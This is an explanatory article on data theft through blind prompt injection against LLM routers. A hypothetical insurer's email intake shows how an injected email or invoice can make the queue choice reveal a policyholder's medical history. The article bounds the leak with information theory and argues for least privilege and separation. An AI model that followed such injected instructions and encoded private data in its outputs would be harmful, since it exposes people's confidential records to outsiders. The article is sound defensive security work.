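# Limiting what an LLM router can read and do, as a defence against data theft by blind prompt injection

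## What is a blind prompt injection against an LLM router?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Developers build applications by writing a prompt that contains their instructions and the material for the task, then using the model's continuation as the answer. Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions that do things like look up a customer's record or send an email. The surrounding software runs a tool when the model's output calls for it.

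An LLM router is the part of an application that uses a language model to decide where to send an incoming message. It contains a classifier, a model call that reads the message and returns one label from a list. The label is called the route, and the team, program or other model that then receives the message is called the handler.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. An injection is blind when the attacker never sees the model's text and learns only from some outward effect, which for a router is usually the route it chooses. If the router's prompt contains private data, an injection can make the route depend on that data, and anyone who can see the route learns something about it. This is a form of exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it, even though none of the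 private text leaves the system.

"LLM router" can also mean a component that decides which of two or more language models should answer a query, typically so that a cheap model can take the easy ones. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) uses the term this way. *RerouteGuard* (2026) sorts attacks on these routers by aim into running up the operator's costs, degrading the answers and getting past safety measures. Those attackers care which model answers, whereas an attacker after private data may not care where the message goes, as long as the destination depends on the secret.

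### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives the developer's instructions and the incoming message as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction because nothing inside it marks the CV as data and the recruiter's text as instructions.

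Developers add markers that label each stretch of text as coming from the system's owner, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether those labels determine how a model represents the text internally. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different markers so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took a conversation about gardening in which a model had reasoned before answering, and relabelled all of it as user text. The probes still gave the passages in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being its own reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion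 about the source to 70% where they measured the most. An email that sounds like an instruction from the right person can therefore get some of the authority the model gives that person.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training removes the problem entirely. Suppose a classifier tries to tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from the developer or an outsider. If both are equally likely, the lowest achievable error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best classifier errs one time in a hundred. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap, and developers and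 outsiders use largely the same words.

That overlap is certain for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume it also holds in the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context, which is plausible given how often injections work. The formula is one step in their proof that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee that the model's control decisions depend on what an outside text means and never on how it is encoded. They count routing among those decisions, and they exempt systems in which something outside the model decides.

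Models aren't guaranteed to resist injections, but training has made failures much rarer. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes teaching models to rank the sources of their instructions by trust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's September model resisted 99.79% of injections planted in third-party content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. It also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by users to override the developer. OpenAI ran the test with its own automated attacker, the same approach it uses in training, so people with new ideas may do better. Even if the 99.79% figure is accurate, about one planted injection in 480 gets through. An attacker can send 480 messages to an email address that accepts mail from anybody, and can probably reuse any wording that works.

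### An insurer's email intake

Customers of a hypothetical insurer all email a single address. A router sorts the emails into five queues: new claims, existing claims, billing, policy changes and complaints. Each queue sends its own automatic acknowledgement, so the sender can tell from the reply which queue the email went to.

Short emails are hard to sort. "Any news?" could be about an open claim or a refund, depending on who sent it. So the developer has the software look for a policy number in the email, fetch that policyholder's file and put it in the prompt with the message, which improves the sorting. Nobody checks that the sender is the policyholder, since the classifier only sorts emails and never writes to anyone.

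Now somebody else writes in, such as an estranged relative who has the policy number from an old letter. The email contains an injection that tells the classifier to pick one queue if the policyholder has claimed for cancer treatment and another if not. The classifier returns an ordinary label, the router forwards the email, and the queue sends its stock acknowledgement. A filter that scans outgoing mail for personal data would find nothing wrong, but the relative can tell from which queue replied whether the policyholder has claimed for the treatment. The fact about the treatment is the secret, and the acknowledgement is the observable outcome, meaning anything the attacker can see that depends on what the system did. The relative can write again with another question, and with five queues to choose from, each email can reveal slightly more than two yes-or-no answers.

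*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a router-like "action-selector" pattern. The model acts as a switch statement, turning a request into one of several predefined actions and getting nothing back from them. The paper calls such agents immune to prompt injection. In its example of a file-management assistant, this is because the model never looks at any data directly. The insurer's classifier also picks from a short list, but it does look at data, so it loses this protection even though its output is as narrow as the pattern requires.

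The router has no tool for sending anything, so a developer who looks only at its list of tools could easily miss the exposure. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about LLM security, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes it as one of the two rules of thumb that dominate practitioners' thinking. Here, the file is the private data, the email is the untrusted content, and the acknowledgement is the external communication. Removing one of the three is not always enough. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, points to research showing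 attacks that work with only two of them present.

### Who the attacker is, and what they can see

The estranged relative emails the system to get somebody else's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar case, in which the user of a booking assistant slips in a question about a friend's reservations. An attacker may also want the operator's own data, such as a password or a business rule in the developer's instructions. For an attacker who writes to the system directly, "blind" means that the reply contains none of the model's own words. The relative sees a stock acknowledgement, but never the file or the classifier's output. However, the relative always gets some reply and can use it to adjust the next email.

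Other attackers, instead of writing to the system themselves, put an injection in a document that it will process on a victim's behalf, a method that *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) named indirect prompt injection. At the insurer, the attacker might be a garage that repairs a policyholder's car and puts an injection in the invoice. The policyholder forwards the invoice, and the classifier reads it alongside the policyholder's file. That lookup is proper because the file is the sender's own. The acknowledgement goes to the policyholder, so the garage is blind in a stricter sense, seeing neither the model's text nor the system's reply. It learns something only if the route has a further effect that reaches it, for instance if one queue automatically sends repairers a message to confirm their bills.

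The difference matters for the fix. Checking that the sender owns the policy would stop the relative and do nothing about the garage.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant without seeing the model's output. They made 461,640 submissions, each an email for the assistant to read while it served somebody else. The goal was to make the assistant send an email that its user had not asked for. At the hardest level, that email had to contain a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox. When the organisers later replayed attacks from the contest against GPT-5 mini, 47% succeeded. They also summarised the successful techniques in a guide for generating new attacks. Of 500 attacks generated that way, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against the larger GPT-5.2.

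The organisers told these contestants after every attempt which steps had succeeded, and the garage would not have that help. The gap between the two models in the last test is still a bad sign for routers, because developers tend to use small, cheap models for jobs like sorting messages.

### The comparison with blind SQL injection

Web developers have seen this kind of leak before, in databases. Applications query databases in a language called SQL, and if an application pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the database may run part of it as a command. This is called SQL injection. Many sites responded by showing only generic error messages, which hid the database's output but didn't fix the flaw. Attackers can still exploit it through blind SQL injection, which OWASP's *Blind SQL Injection* defines as asking the database true-or-false questions and working out the answers from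 how the application responds. The page may look different when the answer is true, or it may look the same but take longer to arrive. OWASP says the missing output makes theft harder but not impossible.

The insurer's file corresponds to the database, and the acknowledgement corresponds to the page that changes. Hiding the model's text from the sender corresponds to showing the generic error message.

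Language models can leak in this way even when they refuse to cooperate. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes tests on models that held a secret in their instructions. How often Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro refused a request depended on the secret, so its refusals gave information away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. MiMo's refusals were common in one case but not universal, so an attacker may have to ask the same question repeatedly and count the refusals, whereas a database answers the same way each time.

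The comparison with SQL injection holds for how data leaks, but David C argues that it fails for the remedy, and that security staff who miss this will choose the wrong protections. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database then treats the input as a value whatever it contains, so nothing has to recognise an attack. A language model has no separate slot for input, since, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

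David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a form of an older problem, the confused deputy. A deputy is a component with its own privileges, and it is confused when a party with fewer privileges gets it to use them on that party's behalf. The relative isn't allowed to open any customer's file, but can exploit the insurer's intake software, which may open all of them, by writing to it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage with safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

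GPT-6 Astra's scores, published nine months after that post, show that training has gone further than a reader of the post might have expected. But they are still success rates, whereas a parameterised query rules out SQL injection by design. The nearest equivalent for a language model is outside the model, where Pant and colleagues drew their exemption. Ordinary software can control which records enter the prompt and which tool calls go through, and no wording in an email changes how that software runs. David C passes on one rule for such software to enforce, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

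Two defences limit what a router can read and do. Least privilege gives the router only the data it needs to choose a route, so a hijacked classifier has nothing private to encode in that choice. Separation makes the classifier a quarantined model, meaning a call that reads untrusted text and has no tools. It also keeps the classifier apart from the privileged model, which can reach private records, so an injected email cannot make the classifier fetch them.

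## How much can an attacker learn from the route alone?

The estranged relative who writes to the insurer sees only one of five stock acknowledgements. Information theory sets an upper limit on how much that reply can reveal, however the attacker words the injection and whichever model reads it. Security researchers have long applied the theory to hidden channels inside computers. Millen (1987) connected it to the formal models of the time, which could show whether information flowed from one part of a system to another but not how fast.

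The theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, such as the result of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a secret, written H(S), is the attacker's uncertainty about it before seeing anything. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the values the secret could have, where p is the probability of each value. If there are M equally likely values, the entropy is log₂(M). A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so its entropy is 13.3 bits, and a random 128-bit encryption key has 128 bits. A yes-or-no fact has at most one bit, and less if one answer is more likely. If one policyholder in twenty has claimed for cancer treatment, the entropy of that fact is only 0.29 bits, because the relative could guess "no" without writing at all and would usually be right.

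Mutual information is the average amount by which that uncertainty falls when the attacker sees an outcome. If R is the route, then I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R), where H(S|R) is the uncertainty about the secret that remains once the attacker knows the route. I(S;R) is zero if the route is independent of the secret, and equals H(S) if the route determines the secret. The leak per request is the value of I(S;R) for a single request.

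### The ceiling on one request and on many

Mutual information is symmetric. Knowing the route reduces uncertainty about the secret by exactly as much as knowing the secret would reduce uncertainty about the route, so I(S;R) also equals H(R) − H(R|S). The second term cannot be negative, which means the leak is never more than H(R), the entropy of the route itself. The entropy of something with k possible values is greatest when all k are equally likely, and it is then log₂(k). So:

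I(S;R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂(k)

With five queues, one email to the insurer leaks at most log₂(5) = 2.32 bits.

Here k is the number of outcomes the attacker can tell apart, which may differ from the number of labels. If the insurer's software sends no acknowledgement when the classifier returns something that isn't on its list, silence is a sixth outcome and the ceiling rises to 2.58 bits. The garage learns only whether a message about its bill arrives, so k is 2 and it gets at most one bit per invoice. Moskowitz and Kang's *Covert Channels* (1994), a US Naval Research Laboratory paper, distinguishes channels in which the reply varies from channels in which the same reply arrives at different times, and a system can have both. If the relative could also tell a slow acknowledgement from a fast one, the five queues would give ten outcomes and a ceiling of 3.32 bits.

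The total leak over several requests is the sum of what each route reveals beyond the earlier ones (the chain rule for mutual information). With k possible routes, each request adds at most log₂(k) bits, so n requests leak at most n × log₂(k) bits, even if the attacker uses earlier replies to write each new email.

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, calculate how many requests an attacker needs against company assistants that search internal documents. If each reply leaks at most ℓ bits, learning the whole secret takes at least H(S)/ℓ requests. The bound follows from the chain rule alone, so it does not depend on the attacks they simulated. It also covers free text, where ℓ can be large. They estimate that a reply in which only one token depends on the secret could carry about log₂ of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary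 of 100,000 tokens, that is 16.6 bits, so one token could give away the whole PIN and eight could give away the key. Restricting the classifier to a short list of labels therefore slows an attacker down a lot.

### What an injection adds

A route can leak a little in ordinary use too. Suppose one in four policyholders has an open claim, and the router sends "Any news?" to the existing-claims queue only for them. By sending that email once, the relative learns whether the policyholder has an open claim, which is 0.81 bits of information. Sending it again adds nothing, so repeated emails can't reveal what the claim is for. The developer's sorting rules determine what the route reveals, which is rarely what an attacker wants to know.

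An attacker with a working injection can choose a new question each time. Balashov and colleagues model the attacker as choosing, at every turn, the request with the greatest expected information gain given the replies so far, and they compare this to the game of Twenty Questions. Choosing questions this way also brings the attacker close to the ceiling of 2.32 bits, which a question reaches when it splits the remaining possibilities evenly among the five queues. A question whose answer is nearly always the same leaks almost nothing.

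A nine-digit project code, for example, has about 30 bits of entropy, so an attacker can identify it among a billion possible codes with 30 yes-or-no answers.

### Long secrets and short ones

This table gives the smallest number of requests that could fully reveal each of four secrets. The last column includes the effect of noise, which makes the answers the attacker receives unreliable.

| Secret | Entropy in bits | Five queues | Two outcomes | Two outcomes, wrong 10% of the time |
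|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no medical flag | at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| Nine-digit code | 29.9 | 13 | 30 | 57 |
| 128-bit key | 128 | 56 | 128 | 242 |

Counting the possible routes confirms the figure for the PIN. Five emails can produce 5⁵ = 3,125 different sequences of queues, which is too few to tell 10,000 PINs apart. Six emails can produce 15,625, which is enough.

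These numbers are for an attacker who wants to be certain. The ceiling limits the average leak, so a lucky attacker can learn more. Someone who asks whether the PIN is one particular number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a yes, which would reveal all 13.3 bits. Partial knowledge can also be enough. After five well-chosen emails, the relative would have three or four candidates left. If the insurer's phone line allows three attempts at the PIN, the chance of getting in is as high as 94%. Five emails about the key would still leave more than 116 bits unknown, which is too many to guess.

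So a narrow channel protects long secrets but does little to protect short, sensitive facts. Software could send 56 emails in a minute, but the insurer could notice 56 odd emails about one policy, or stop them with a cap on requests. Balashov and colleagues add that an attacker who fears detection will accept a smaller leak per request, which raises the number of emails needed further. None of this protects the medical flag, which takes a single email to steal. An attacker with a list of policy numbers could send one email for each, so no policy would receive more than one suspicious message.

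Moskowitz and Kang made this point about computer systems in general. Designers usually judged a hidden channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it could carry information over a long period. Moskowitz and Kang described a channel that carries one bit per use, and each use takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. An intake system that doubled the wait after every email from the same sender would behave this way, and the relative would have the answer about the treatment before the delays began.

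The proposed "small message criterion", used alongside capacity, has a designer state how long a message must be to do harm, how accurately it must arrive, and how quickly. For the insurer, the message is one bit long and takes one email. Only accuracy is left to establish, and it depends on how reliably the classifier follows the injected instruction.

### The effect of noise

A classifier may misread an injection, ignore it, or label it differently from one day to the next. *About Chapter 1* (MacKay, 2003), the opening of an information theory textbook, covers the simplest case, a channel that carries a yes or a no and flips it with probability f. Its capacity is 1 − H₂(f) bits per use, where H₂(f) = f × log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) × log₂(1/(1 − f)). If 10% of answers are wrong, H₂ is 0.47, and each request carries at most 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes almost half the capacity because the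 attacker doesn't know which answers are wrong. Dividing the PIN's 13.3 bits by 0.53 gives just over 25, so the attacker needs at least 26 requests instead of 14.

A real attacker would need more than 26 emails. The attacker can reduce errors from noise by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. MacKay's formula gives an error rate of about 3% per question when each is asked three times, and 0.9% when each is asked five times. Asking 14 yes-or-no questions five times each takes 70 emails and gives an 89% chance that all 14 majority answers are right. Schemes that use some answers to check others can approach the 0.53-bit limit, but only for long messages.

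Noise protects the medical flag much less than it protects a PIN. Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it points to by (1 − f)/f, which is 9 here. If the relative thought both answers equally likely beforehand, one email gives an answer that is 90% likely to be right. If only one policyholder in twenty has had the treatment, a single "yes" raises the probability to just 32%, because most of the yeses come from people who have not. A second "yes" raises it to 81% and a third to 97%, so noise adds two emails here, compared with dozens for a PIN.

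Ten per cent noise is a mild assumption if the model is good at resisting injections. By OpenAI's figure, about one planted injection in 480 gets through against GPT-6 Astra. If each email were an independent attempt at a yes-or-no question, the leak would be at most about 0.002 bits per request, and extracting the PIN would take more than 6,000 emails. But the attempts are not independent, since the attacker can probably reuse successful wording, and the channel may be nearly noise-free after the first success.

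### A law for the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) argue in *Bits Leaked per Query* that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where ε is the probability of failure the attacker will accept and I is the information that one query leaks about what the attacker wants to know. Halving the leak doubles this minimum, while cutting ε tenfold adds only a fixed number of queries.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacker tried to extract the developer's hidden instructions, get harmful answers past the model's safety training (jailbreaks), or recover text the model had been made to forget. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 faced only the jailbreaks. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the model's reasoning, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000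 queries.

If the law is right, a log-log plot of queries against leak should be a line with a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, because they made no use of what leaked. Kaneko and Baldwin write that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but in their table DeepSeek-R1 has a p-value of 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Its slope was −1.03, so the difference would hardly matter to a defender.

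Showing the reasoning or the token probabilities let an attacker learn roughly 0.5 more bits per query. This reduced the number of queries an attack needed from about a thousand to about a hundred with the probabilities, and to a few dozen with the full reasoning. Few routers show a sender either, but some applications might display a confidence score beside the chosen queue. A score in whole percentages could increase the possible outcomes from five to about 500, and the most an attacker could learn per query from 2.32 bits to 9, though an attacker would struggle to control the score that precisely.

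The inverse relationship is well supported, but the formula does not give a strict minimum number of queries. For a two-way answer that is wrong 10% of the time and a tolerated error (ε) of 1%, it gives 13 queries, whereas MacKay's majority vote needs only five. If the route is noise-free, one email reveals the medical flag with certainty, yet the formula's answer grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Kaneko and Baldwin's proof that attackers can match the law excludes this case by assuming that every possible output always has some chance of appearing. In the first example, a defender who set the limit just below 13 queries would still allow the attack to succeed.

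The short formula also leaves out the size of the secret. For the 128-bit key, five queues and a 1% error, it gives a valid but useless minimum of three emails. Kaneko and Baldwin give a longer version for secrets with K equally likely values, ((1 − ε) × log₂(K) − 1)/I, which gives 55, close to the 56 from simple counting. The longer version assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed and all follow the same distribution. An attacker who changes the question each time breaks the second assumption, though the log₂(k) ceiling still holds.

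Their measured leaks are also hard to apply to a router. The experiments estimated how much a reply revealed about whether the attack would succeed, not how much it revealed about a secret's content, so the 0.5 bits can't be compared directly with the insurer's 2.32. The estimation methods also tend to err on the low side. Kaneko and Baldwin call that conservative, but a defender who underestimates the leak will overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, adds that delays, caching and safety filters in real systems can leak extra information or hide some of it, which the estimates do not capture.

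Every test let the attacker see at least the model's text, and none used a channel as narrow as a route. Kaneko and Baldwin found that making the models' output less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries an attack needed, but a router developer who followed that advice could increase the leak. Once an injection has made the route depend on the secret, randomness in the choice of label makes the secret harder to infer, so a classifier that always returns its most likely label gives the attacker a clearer signal.

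## What does limiting the router's access to data prevent?

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This applies to reading data as well as to actions such as deleting a file or sending money. In one of the paper's examples, an airline lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name, but may withhold permission to print the whole passenger list.

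Under least privilege, the insurer's classifier would get only the email and a description of each queue. The developer would need a good reason to add anything else, including the policy file.

### Why the leak falls to zero

Suppose the classifier's prompt contains only the email, the queue descriptions and some fixed instructions. When the estranged relative writes in, nothing in that prompt depends on whether the policyholder has claimed for cancer treatment. The route depends only on the prompt and the model's random token choices, which are also unrelated to the policyholder. Each queue would therefore be exactly as likely if the policyholder's medical history were different. The relative can still use an injection to make the classifier return any label, but learns nothing about the policyholder's medical history from seeing it.

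Information theorists call the general rule the data processing inequality. Let X be everything the classifier sees. The secret S can affect the route R only through X, so:

I(S;R) ≤ I(S;X)

If X is independent of the secret, the right-hand side is zero, so each request leaks nothing. Sending more emails doesn't help the attacker. The second email can depend on the first acknowledgement, but that acknowledgement contained no information about the secret, so the second prompt is independent of the secret too. The same holds for every later email. By contrast, the log₂(k) ceiling limits only the leak per request, so the total can grow with the number of requests.

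Saltzer and Schroeder point out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it means anticipating every possible threat. The zero-leak argument avoids that problem for this one channel because it doesn't depend on the wording of the attack or the quality of the model. It would hold even for a classifier that obeyed every injection it read.

If the developer withholds most of the file but includes a few private fields F in the prompt, the inequality also implies that all the emails an attacker ever sends can reveal at most H(F) bits on average, where H(F) is the entropy of those fields. If the only such field shows whether the policyholder has an open claim, the limit is 0.81 bits, as before. Even if the relative sent a thousand emails, they would learn only whether there is an open claim and whatever that implies.

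"Everything the classifier sees" includes more than the policy file. A developer could bring private data back in by putting real customers' emails in the prompt as examples, keeping a memory that carries over from one sender to the next, or fine-tuning the model on old files. The message itself can also contain a secret. If the policyholder mentions the treatment when forwarding the garage's invoice, the classifier's input contains both the treatment and the garage's injection, so removing the policy file does not protect that secret.

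### Rebuilding the insurer's intake

The developer starts by removing the policy file from the prompt, then passwords and access keys. The classifier doesn't connect to anything, so the surrounding software can hold those credentials. Business rules are easier to overlook. If the instructions tell the classifier to send claims above £10,000 to a fraud team, an injection can make the route reveal that threshold, so the software should apply the rule instead. The queue descriptions have to stay, so the developer should write them on the assumption that customers will read them.

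The new intake then works like this:

1. The software builds the prompt from the email, the queue descriptions and the fixed instructions. It no longer searches the email for a policy number.
2. The classifier returns a label. If the label isn't on the list, the software passes the email to a person.
3. The chosen queue sends its stock acknowledgement. Nothing has opened the file yet, so neither the wording nor the timing of the reply can depend on it.
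4. The software establishes who the sender is, for instance by having them log in to the insurer's website. The address on an email is weak evidence, because people can forge it.
5. The database returns the verified sender's own record, and only the columns that the chosen queue uses. Billing sees payments but no medical claims.

The relative now gets an acknowledgement and a request to log in. The garage learns nothing from the classifier's choice unless the policyholder's own message reveals something. But if the handler is also a language model, it reads the garage's invoice together with the file, so it needs its own protection.

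Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" applies to the first and last steps. A design should deny access by default and specify the conditions for granting it. The developer should therefore list the fields that go into the prompt, rather than those to strip out. If the insurer adds a column for mental health notes next year, a list of permitted fields will keep it out of the prompt without anyone having to update the list.

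### Whose file the software may open

The original intake software would open any file for anyone who supplied the policy number, and common tools make this mistake easy to make. OAuth is the standard that lets an application act on someone's account in another service. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), its permissions cover a type of operation, such as reading a profile, rather than the particular record a task needs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an audit of common agent frameworks. The frameworks controlled which tools an agent could use but by default did not authorise each call. At the insurer, such a framework would check that the intake software may look up files, but not whether this sender may see this file.

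The NCSC's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The NCSC's David C gives the example of email. Nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model that reads outsiders' emails shouldn't have that access either.

The rule easily covers the relative, who has no right to the file. To cover the garage, the developer has to apply the rule to whoever wrote the text, who may not be the sender. The policyholder is allowed to see the file, but the garage that wrote the invoice isn't, so a model reading the invoice shouldn't see the file. Software usually can't tell who wrote each part of an email. For a public inbox, it is safest to assume that any message may contain a stranger's words, and so to give the classifier no files.

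Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply least privilege to their booking assistant in two ways. The assistant gets the same access to calendars as the user it is working for, so a user who asks about a friend's bookings gets nothing. They expect the assistant to be just as useful with this limit, but it is still exposed to injections in events that other people have created and in text from hotels or restaurants. So they also stop it reading event descriptions when it looks for free time slots. This can keep out an injection as well as private details, because a description may contain both. The insurer's limit can only protect the secret, because its classifier has to read the email that may contain the injection.

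In the same paper's example of a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, the customer can supply credentials when the model tries an action such as starting a return, or the system can block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The session-wide block is simpler for the insurer, as long as the verified identity comes from the login and not from anything in the email.

### When the route should depend on the file

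Sometimes the file should affect the route. Suppose the insurer flags vulnerable customers, such as people who were recently bereaved, and wants a specially trained team to handle their emails. Putting the flag in the prompt would let an injection act on it. The classifier can instead sort the email without the flag, and a fixed rule in code can check whether the verified sender is flagged and, if so, redirect the email.

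If the special team has its own acknowledgement, anyone who can log in as the policyholder can still learn about the flag by sending an ordinary email, with no injection. An injection can affect the classifier's label but not which column the software reads, so no number of emails will reveal whether the policyholder has had cancer treatment, beyond what the flag implies.

If one policyholder in ten has the flag, its entropy is 0.47 bits, so all the emails together can reveal at most 0.47 bits about it on average. But when someone does have the flag, a reply from the special team reveals it completely. The insurer can prevent this by choosing the acknowledgement from the classifier's label before the software looks up the flag, so that the reply doesn't depend on the flag. A noticeably faster answer from the special team could still reveal it.

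The possible leak includes every attribute that any rule uses. If one rule checks billing emails for missed payments and another checks claims emails for an open claim, an attacker can steer an email to each rule and learn both facts. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an attacker could learn up to ten bits over several emails, even with only two queues.

A fixed rule can also recover much of the accuracy the classifier lost by not seeing the file. For "Any news?", the classifier could return the label "asks for an update". The software would then send the email to existing claims if the verified sender has an open claim, and to billing otherwise. The sender would learn from the reply whether they have an open claim, which they presumably know already.

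### Tests of agents that receive less data

Much of the research on withholding data concerns assistants that act for a user. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant a made-up user's personal details and had it deal with an outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The outside party asked for one detail at a time and, in the attacks, also invented circumstances that seemed to justify sharing it.

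The defence used two models. The first, the minimiser, read the user's task and all the data, and selected the fields the task needed. The second talked to the outsider and had only those fields. Nothing the outsider wrote reached the minimiser, so an attack could at worst extract the fields already selected.

The table gives results for 20 types of personal detail and six tasks. Privacy is the share of inappropriate requests in which the assistant protected the data. Utility is the share of appropriate requests that it answered correctly.

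| Model | Privacy under attack, all data | Privacy under attack, selected data | Utility without attack, all data | Utility without attack, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Gemini Ultra also labelled what was appropriate to share, which probably inflates its scores. All four models are old, and current ones would probably resist these attacks better, which would shrink the gap between the two privacy columns. But the limit on what an attack can reach doesn't depend on how well the model resists.

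The minimiser's main weakness was in selecting which fields to withhold. On a harder set with 26 types of detail and eight tasks, it withheld on average 90% of the fields it should have, but only 50% for age and 40% for exercise hours. When the task description gave only a broad area, such as health or scheduling, the average fell to 57%. Withheld details could also be inferred from related ones, since an email address often contains a name and may hint at gender or ethnicity.

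Choosing which data to provide is easier for a router. An assistant's task changes with every request, so Bagdasarian and colleagues needed a model to select the data. The insurer's classifier always has the same task, so a developer can choose its fields once, check the choice, and write it into the code.

Filtering with a model also seems to work worse on messy data. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks on copies of a shopping site, GitLab and Reddit. Each task came with a chat, email thread or set of notes that mixed relevant facts with private ones the agent didn't need. Even with no attacker, agents built on GPT models leaked private details in 25% to 46% of tasks, and those built on Llama and Claude in 10% to 12%.

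The researchers had GPT-4o remove unnecessary data beforehand, but the results were unsatisfactory. A prompt that explained the privacy rule with worked examples did better. It raised the share of tasks in which the GPT-4o agent leaked nothing from 64% to 92%, though the share it completed fell from 46% to 42%. The minimiser in *AirGapAgent* may have done better than the GPT-4o filter because it worked on named fields. A policy file has both named fields and free text. The database can easily leave out a column, but a claims handler's notes could mention anything, so the insurer should withhold them entirely.

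Asking a model what it would share is a poor way to choose the fields. GPT-4o mini scored 89% on privacy when the researchers asked whether sharing each detail was acceptable, but the agent built on it kept private details out of only 54% of tasks. The two Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested. (The paper shows a larger gap for GPT-4o mini, but the agent scores in that comparison match the agents' task-completion rates, not their privacy scores.)

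### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

A developer could leave the file within the model's reach and tell the model not to use it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that filled in web forms. The user supplied a summary that lacked one thing the form asked for, but the agent could still reach more sensitive records. Across three agent frameworks, the agents scored about 37% on the paper's measures of unauthorised disclosure.

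Explicit instructions about which sources to open and which fields to submit helped only partly. The share of runs that finished the task without any unauthorised disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%, while the share that finished it at all fell from over 40% to 29.8%. On a medical form, the instructions stopped the disclosures, but the agents often still opened sensitive records. Leaving private data off a form is enough to keep it safe, but a router can leak data its classifier has read, because the choice of label can depend on what the classifier read.

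Cheong and colleagues got much better results by checking each form just before the agent submitted it. A separate model cleared any optional field whose content didn't come from the user's summary, which removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosure. It left required fields alone so that the form would still go through, and some private details still leaked through them. A route is like a required field because the router must always return one. Every label on the list is legitimate, so a check on the output would find nothing to remove.

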